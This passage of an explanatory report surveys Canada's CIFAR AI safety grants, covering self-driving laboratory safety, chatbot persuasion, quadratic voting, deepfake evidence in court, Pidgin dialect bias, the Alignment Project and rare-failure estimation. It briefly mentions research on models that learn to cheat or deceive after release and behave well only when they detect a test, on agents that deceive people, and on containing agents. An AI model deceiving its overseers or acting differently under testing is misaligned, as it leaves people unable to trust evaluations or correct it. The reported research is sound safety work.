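*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) used a version of this rule to sample the hidden steps between a question and an answer in models that reason about images. That makes Bengio's plan more credible, but if the model that supplies the scores underestimates how often agents deceive people, the monitor will too.

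No known paper had credited this grant by December 2026. The grant's goal resembles that of LawZero's Scientist AI, and Canada has pledged LawZero 1,500 times the amount of the Catalyst Grant. It will be hard to tell which funding produced any success.

### Alán Aspuru-Guzik: safety for self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. A chemist has time to notice if a chatbot suggests a dangerous mixture, but a robot may simply make it. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a preprint that predates the grants, argued that safety must become a central concern as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry.

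Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, borrowed ideas from aviation for his design. It has a physical black box like an aircraft's, several AI agents that oversee safety, and a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that monitors its conditions. A black box mainly helps investigators after an accident, and it would be most useful if laboratories shared what they learned from it, as airlines do.

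A digital twin can also prevent accidents. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system, apparently from outside the project, that simulates each experiment before the robots begin. It rejects instructions that would pour 60 millilitres into a 50-millilitre flask, drive a robot into other equipment or combine incompatible chemicals. However, it can only enforce limits that somebody has entered, so it may miss the dangers of new reactions, which these laboratories exist partly to try.

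*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) may refer to the oversight agents. In that study, humans prepared the reaction plate and approved limits within which an AI agent chose measurements and analysed the results. The paper suggests adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent, to assess hazards before humans approve the limits. The name resembles El Agente, a chemistry agent from Aspuru-Guzik's group, but no published link to the Catalyst Grant has been found.

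### Why the second call went to social scientists

CIFAR announced the first awards on 4 June 2025. Five days later, the Canadian Press observed that governments around the world had been turning from AI safety towards adoption (iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). Canada's AI regulation bill had failed to pass before the election, and the new government planned to emphasise AI's economic potential at the G7 summit.

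Régis said the shift worried her, but that Canada could use its strength in research as soft power. Good research can influence other countries' rules, and Canada has few other ways to affect companies based abroad. But this works only if governments want the advice, and ten grants worth C$1 million in total could not do much to persuade those that don't.

The second call also covered this tension. One of its suggested questions was how the public's view of safety as either a source of trust or a barrier to adoption affects the spread of AI.

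CIFAR chose social scientists and humanists because, it argued, AI is already part of society, so making it safe requires knowledge of how people and institutions behave. Canada also had no established community of such researchers working on AI safety, and CIFAR wanted to build one. In its call, CIFAR suggested learning from the history of nuclear power, aviation and financial regulation. It also encouraged applicants to work with computer scientists and offered to help them find partners.

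Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, described the eight winning projects. Two are on political persuasion and voting. The other six study:

- how well AI can correct false beliefs among English- and French-speaking Canadians
- how Indigenous communities could govern AI, drawing on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace and on Elinor Ostrom's theory of shared resources
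- how to give language models a better grasp of social norms and institutions
- how to certify AI for particular professional roles, in fields such as health care and finance
- when a chatbot's apparent empathy leads people to trust it too much and make worse medical decisions
- whether "red-team" AI can protect public consultations from biased information

### Does a chatbot become more persuasive over time?

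Most research on AI persuasion measures the effect of one conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their views on a political issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot or read a message from one, and immediately rated their views again. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that earlier studies found shifts in attitude of 10 percentage points or more. The conversations in its own study lasted seven minutes on average and also had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

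Many people use the same chatbot every day. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are running an experiment in several waves, with a nationally representative sample of voters, to compare the effects of repeated and single conversations. If one conversation moves people by six points, three might move them by 18, by the same six, or by less as people learn to resist.

They also want to separate familiarity from personalisation. A chatbot that remembers a voter's worries about rent may persuade because it feels like an acquaintance or because it picks better arguments. One way to tell these apart would be to give some people repeated conversations with a chatbot that uses what they said before, and give others the same number of conversations with one that doesn't.

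Dropouts could bias the comparison. If people who dislike the chatbot leave after the first wave, those who remain will be easier to persuade, and repetition will look more effective than it is. The team will need to follow up with the people who leave, or at least compare them with those who stay. The study began in 2026, and no results had surfaced by December of that year.

### Quadratic voting on how AI should behave

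Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. This records the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo and Rohit Lamba of Cornell University want to give communities a way to express both, using techniques such as quadratic voting.

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one issue uses n² credits. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have 10 credits each and must decide two questions about a community chatbot. Ana strongly opposes letting it describe sacred ceremonies, while Ben and Chloe mildly favor it. Ana cares only mildly about whether it should use informal language, while Ben and Chloe care strongly.

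| | Describe ceremonies? | Use informal language? | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ana | 3 votes against | 1 vote against | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Ben | 1 vote for | 3 votes for | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Chloe | 1 vote for | 3 votes for | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Result | 3–2 against | 6–1 for | |

With one vote per person on each question, Ben and Chloe would win both by 2–1. Here Ana wins on the question that matters most to her, in exchange for having little say on the other.

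Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, each extra vote costs more than the last. The first costs one credit, the second three and the third five. If each vote on an issue is worth v credits to Ana, then n votes give her a net benefit of vn − n², which is greatest at n = v/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit instead, Ana would do best to put all 10 on the ceremonies, and her vote would no longer show how much she cared.

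The system is easy to cheat if people can open several accounts. With nine credits, Ana can buy three votes from a single account, or nine votes by buying one from each of nine accounts. Online voting on AI would need a reliable way to confirm that each voter is a different person, which may conflict with privacy. Voters can also collude, and the project aims to design protocols that resist this kind of strategic behaviour.

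For a vote to change what the model does, developers would also need to turn a result like "3–2 against" into training data or instructions, then check that the model follows it in conversations nobody voted on. A strongly held preference can still be harmful, so a community would still need limits that no number of credits could override. The project is still a plan, and Possnig, Creager and Lamba have yet to show how their protocols would handle these problems.

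## Solution Networks, the Alignment Project and what has been spent

A Solution Network is the program's largest kind of grant. It gives a team C$700,000 over two years, compared with at most C$140,000 for a Catalyst Grant. The team has to build a working tool and put it into use, so a project that produced only papers would have failed. A Catalyst project can be worthwhile even if it only shows that an idea doesn't work.

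CIFAR also runs Solution Networks in health care and agriculture. Under CIFAR's general rules, two co-directors lead a core team of up to six people, including at least one computer or data scientist and one expert in law, ethics or policy. At least one member must come from the setting where people will use the tool. The other networks get three years of funding, so the safety teams have less time to deliver.

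CIFAR asked for expressions of interest in March 2025 and launched two networks on 19 November, one on fake evidence in court and one on Nigerian Pidgin. Brooks (2025) wrote in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that both would develop open-source tools.

### Fake evidence in court

Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto directs the courts network with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Bagheri also won one of the first Catalyst Grants. He told Brooks that forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money, but that people can now do it easily and on a large scale.

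Grossman and Paul Grimm, a former US judge, divide AI-generated evidence into two kinds, as Wilbur (2026) explains in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. With "acknowledged" evidence, everyone agrees that AI was used. For example, one side might offer dark security footage enhanced with AI, and the court has to decide whether the enhancement is reliable. Judges already have rules for this, which let them ask about any scientific method's testing, error rate and bias.

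With "unacknowledged" evidence, one side insists that a recording is real and the other says the event never happened. In a custody case, a parent might play a recording of the other parent screaming at the children. The existing rules help less here because nobody admits to using a tool.

Having an expert examine the recording delays the trial and costs too much for all but the largest cases, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* (2025). The network therefore wants its free tool to serve clerks, judges and people without a lawyer. It also covers court documents with invented citations. By November 2025, Grossman had counted more than 500 cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious opinions or made other misrepresentations. Invented citations are easier to catch than fake videos, since a clerk can check whether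 a case exists.

If the tool labelled genuine recordings as fake, a parent could lose proof of abuse, or a guilty defendant could use the error to dispute real evidence. Defence lawyers in the United States have already begun to use the "deepfake defense", which casts doubt on evidence by pointing out how easily AI can fake it (the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*). A mistaken result from a tool that courts endorse would make this defence much stronger.

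How far a judge should trust the tool also depends on which recordings the court runs through it. With the error rates from the CIPHER example (90 percent of fakes caught, 5 percent of genuine items wrongly flagged), the difference is large:

| | Fakes per 1,000 recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Court checks every recording | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
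| Court checks only doubtful ones | 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

Courts would do better to use the tool only when someone has a specific reason to doubt a recording. If lawyers start challenging genuine recordings as a tactic, its flags will become less reliable again.

A further problem is that some commercial detectors give only a score. The law firm Kennedys warns in *86% fake* that opponents could challenge a proprietary detector under US rules on expert evidence if it has no audit trail. In Grossman's terms, the detector's output is itself acknowledged AI evidence, so the losing side can ask how often the detector is wrong and how it reached its result. If that information is a trade secret, the judge can't properly explain the ruling.

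The network plans to give users a confidence score along with concrete reasons, such as odd shadows, clothing textures or time stamps. Grossman thinks a tool that gets "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way" would still help courts a great deal. That seems right if the confidence scores are accurate, but a mediocre detector with inflated scores could be worse than none. Accurate scores would mean, for example, that about 80 percent of the recordings rated 80 percent likely to be fake are in fact fake.

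Making the tool open source also has a drawback, because forgers can download it and adjust their fakes until they pass. The team plans contests in which outsiders try to "break it", which should expose some weaknesses. But someone will have to keep updating the tool after the grant ends in late 2027.

In March 2026 the team was assembling training data that paired real documents and images with closely matched fakes. The matching is important because if the fakes were all sharper than the real photographs, a model could learn to detect sharpness and then fail in court. The network has since produced *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues. Much the same group wrote a paper on a "CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus". According to the news aggregator PulseAugur's machine-written summary of that paper and one other, AI models struggle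 with sophisticated fake images and people also do poorly. The network can now test detectors, but it hasn't yet shown one that is good enough for a courtroom.

### Language models and Nigerian Pidgin

More than 140 million people, mainly in West Africa, speak Nigerian Pidgin English. Language models trained mostly on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive speech. "Chop", for example, means "eat" in Pidgin, and a filter that relies on the standard English meaning could misread a harmless remark about dinner. Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025) warns that speakers may be locked out of medical chatbots or have their accounts censored or shut down.

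CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias* traces the problem to too little training data in such dialects, a lack of culturally aware tests and undeveloped regulation. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the network, and three of its other four members work at Nigerian universities. The team will build benchmarks for bias and safety and a toolkit for auditing and correcting models. A network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models.

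One way to measure the bias is to test a filter on the same sentences in Pidgin and standard English. If it wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless sentences in standard English and 120 of the same sentences in Pidgin, a Pidgin speaker is six times as likely to have a harmless sentence blocked. The benchmark also needs harmful requests, because otherwise a developer could close the gap by switching the filter off for Pidgin. Both parts need native speakers, because an outsider may not know whether a phrase is an insult or a joke between friends.

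Other people are working on the same gap. *Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) introduced a Pidgin benchmark of over 550 hand-labelled examples that tests whether models understand emotion, sarcasm and culture. The benchmark doesn't measure bias or safety, so the CIFAR network could still produce the first ones that do, as it hopes to. The network's main public output so far seems to be a policy article by Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari, who argue that leadership on Pidgin would help Canada form research partnerships in Africa and enter fast-growing digital economies. That may persuade Canadian officials, but Pidgin speakers will benefit only if the companies that build the models use the benchmarks.

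Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal body that supports research in developing countries, pays part of the network's cost, but neither CIFAR nor Brock gives the amount. Brooks describes the network as "co-funded" by IDRC, while Brock calls the IDRC money "additional", so the C$700,000 may or may not include it.

### The Alignment Project

Both networks deal with harms that AI already causes. The program's main investment in addressing the risks of more advanced systems is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Canada joined in July 2025, when the Canadian institute pledged C$1 million, paid through CIFAR (BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). The fund began with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. Canada's pledge is about 2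 percent of that total.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets, which probably mattered most to economists, physicists and others new to AI safety. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

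One of the 60 projects was LawZero's Scientist AI. BetaKit had reported that Bengio, LawZero's founder, would join the fund's advisory board. In its announcement, the UK institute didn't explain how it handled this conflict of interest.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects in February 2026. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, as well as computing and expert support. Each project's funding for one year is about a fifth of the fund's average grant. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, and a second year for all four would raise that to C$1.32 million. The C$1 million pledge could therefore fund a second year for only two projects, unless CIFAR or another funder adds money.

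More money does not appear to be coming. The UK institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but later said on its Alignment Project website that a similar program that year was unlikely. Canada and the UK renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, promising to cooperate on standards, share more information and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The joint statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), contains no new funding.

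Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on how AI agents misbehave when they work together. A simple example is a rule under which an agent's expected loss from cheating always exceeds its expected gain. The guarantee applies only if the proof's assumption about the agents' goals is correct.

Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying models that learn to cheat or deceive after release. He will test whether further training during use can correct this (Amii, 2026). A negative result would also be useful, because developers would know not to rely on retraining. A clear answer may be hard to get, since a deceptive model could learn to behave well only when it detects a test.

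Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, proposes using simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn. Researchers know the true quantities that produced the simulated data, so they can check whether a model has learned them, which they can't do with text from the web.

### Measuring failures too rare to see in tests

The fourth project, led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, concerns failures so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. If people use a model 100 million times a day and it gives dangerous help once in a million uses, it still gives 100 dangerous answers a day.

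Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

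| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that number is optimistic, because three million rewordings of the same question are not independent tests, and somebody has to judge every answer. An automated judge that misses half of all failures would double the number of tests needed.

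Comparing models is harder still. If one model fails once in a million uses and another fails twice, three million tests of each would produce three and six failures on average. But about one time in five, the worse model would by chance fail no more often than the better one. A regulator could not use this kind of test to set a sensible limit on such failures.

Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives aircraft accidents, rare diseases and manufacturing faults as examples, and calls the analysis of rare events in language models "still in its infancy". Brooks doesn't say which tools Jiang will use, but other researchers have tried two main approaches.

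The first breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score how severe each response is, keep the prompts with the worst responses, and generate variations of those prompts. They then repeat this with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each threshold, six steps reach an event with a probability of

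1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

With 1,000 prompts at each step, that takes about 6,000 tests, not millions. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for excessively long responses and 10 of those models for repetitive responses too. Length is easy to score by degrees, but a model either reveals a password or doesn't, so there may be no near misses to follow.

The second approach, importance sampling, uses a deliberately less safe version of the model. Suppose this version fails one time in ten, and each of its harmful answers is 100,000 times as likely as in the original. In 1,000 tests it fails about 100 times. The tester counts each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure, which gives 0.001 failures in 1,000 tests, or one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this approach because some questions produce a harmful answer only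 after 10,000 or more attempts. The main difficulty is making the unsafe version fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely shows, the estimate will probably be too low.

Any such estimate also depends on what people ask. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are meant for comparing models on a fixed set of prompts and do not predict how often failures happen in real use. An attacker who searches for the worst prompt can make a one-in-a-million failure happen every time. Jiang's framework would be most useful for accidental failures and for checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the last.

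Several other teams published methods in 2026. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a method that abandons unpromising answers partway through and shifts computation to those that seem to be heading for a failure. Jiang's project is therefore less unusual than it was when CIFAR announced it. Its title refers to a "unified" framework, which would help testers if it showed which method to trust for which kind of failure. No results from the project have appeared yet.

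### Work at the national AI institutes

CIFAR also credits the program with work at the three national AI institutes. In a review of 2025, Davidson highlights Mila's AI Safety Studio, which develops safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots. Davidson also describes a Vector study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the study's results are now mainly of historical interest, though its methods may still be useful.

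Amii built a five-person safety team in 2025, with two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer, a postdoctoral fellow and a program leader. In *Amii Trust & Safety*, Lefaivre Škopac (2026) says the team plans to study weaknesses in leading models and test new safeguards. She describes this work as done in tandem with the CAISI Research Program but gives no budget.

### What CIFAR has awarded

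| Award | Announced | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$1.0 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$1.4 million |
| Alignment Project, first year | February 2026 | 4 | C$0.66 million |
| Second Catalyst Grants | March 2026 | 8 | just over C$1 million |
| Total | | 24 | about C$4.1 million |

The first two rows add up to the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reported for 2025. By the end of March 2026, the announced awards totaled about 15 percent of the program's C$27 million, and about a third of the contribution agreement's term had passed. No later awards are known, and nearly half of the term had passed by December 2026.

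CIFAR may have spent some of the other 85 percent, because the total leaves out whatever the program pays for safety work at the national institutes, as well as CIFAR's own staff, meetings and administration. CIFAR has not published a breakdown of these costs, and they could be large. But the total may overstate what CIFAR itself has paid so far, because IDRC covers part of the dialect network and several of the grants run into 2027 or 2028.

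Still, C$4.1 million is a slow start for a program whose value depends on research. To put even half of the C$27 million into grants like these, CIFAR would have to award another C$9.4 million by March 2029. It would have to do so fairly soon, because a two-year project must begin by spring 2027 to finish within the agreement.

### Whether governments use the research

The agreement with ISED calls for knowledge that policy makers can use. Solomon, the AI minister, praised the Solution Networks and the Alignment Project grants when CIFAR announced them, but no department, regulator or court is known to have based a decision on any of the 24 projects. Most are probably too new for that. The courts network has the most obvious public user, and a trial in even one family court would be better evidence of usefulness than another dataset.

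University of Toronto and Vector researchers developed guidance on containing AI agents, which the Canadian institute published in late 2026 (University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*). This is the closest thing to government use, but it is unclear whether the CIFAR program paid for any of the work.
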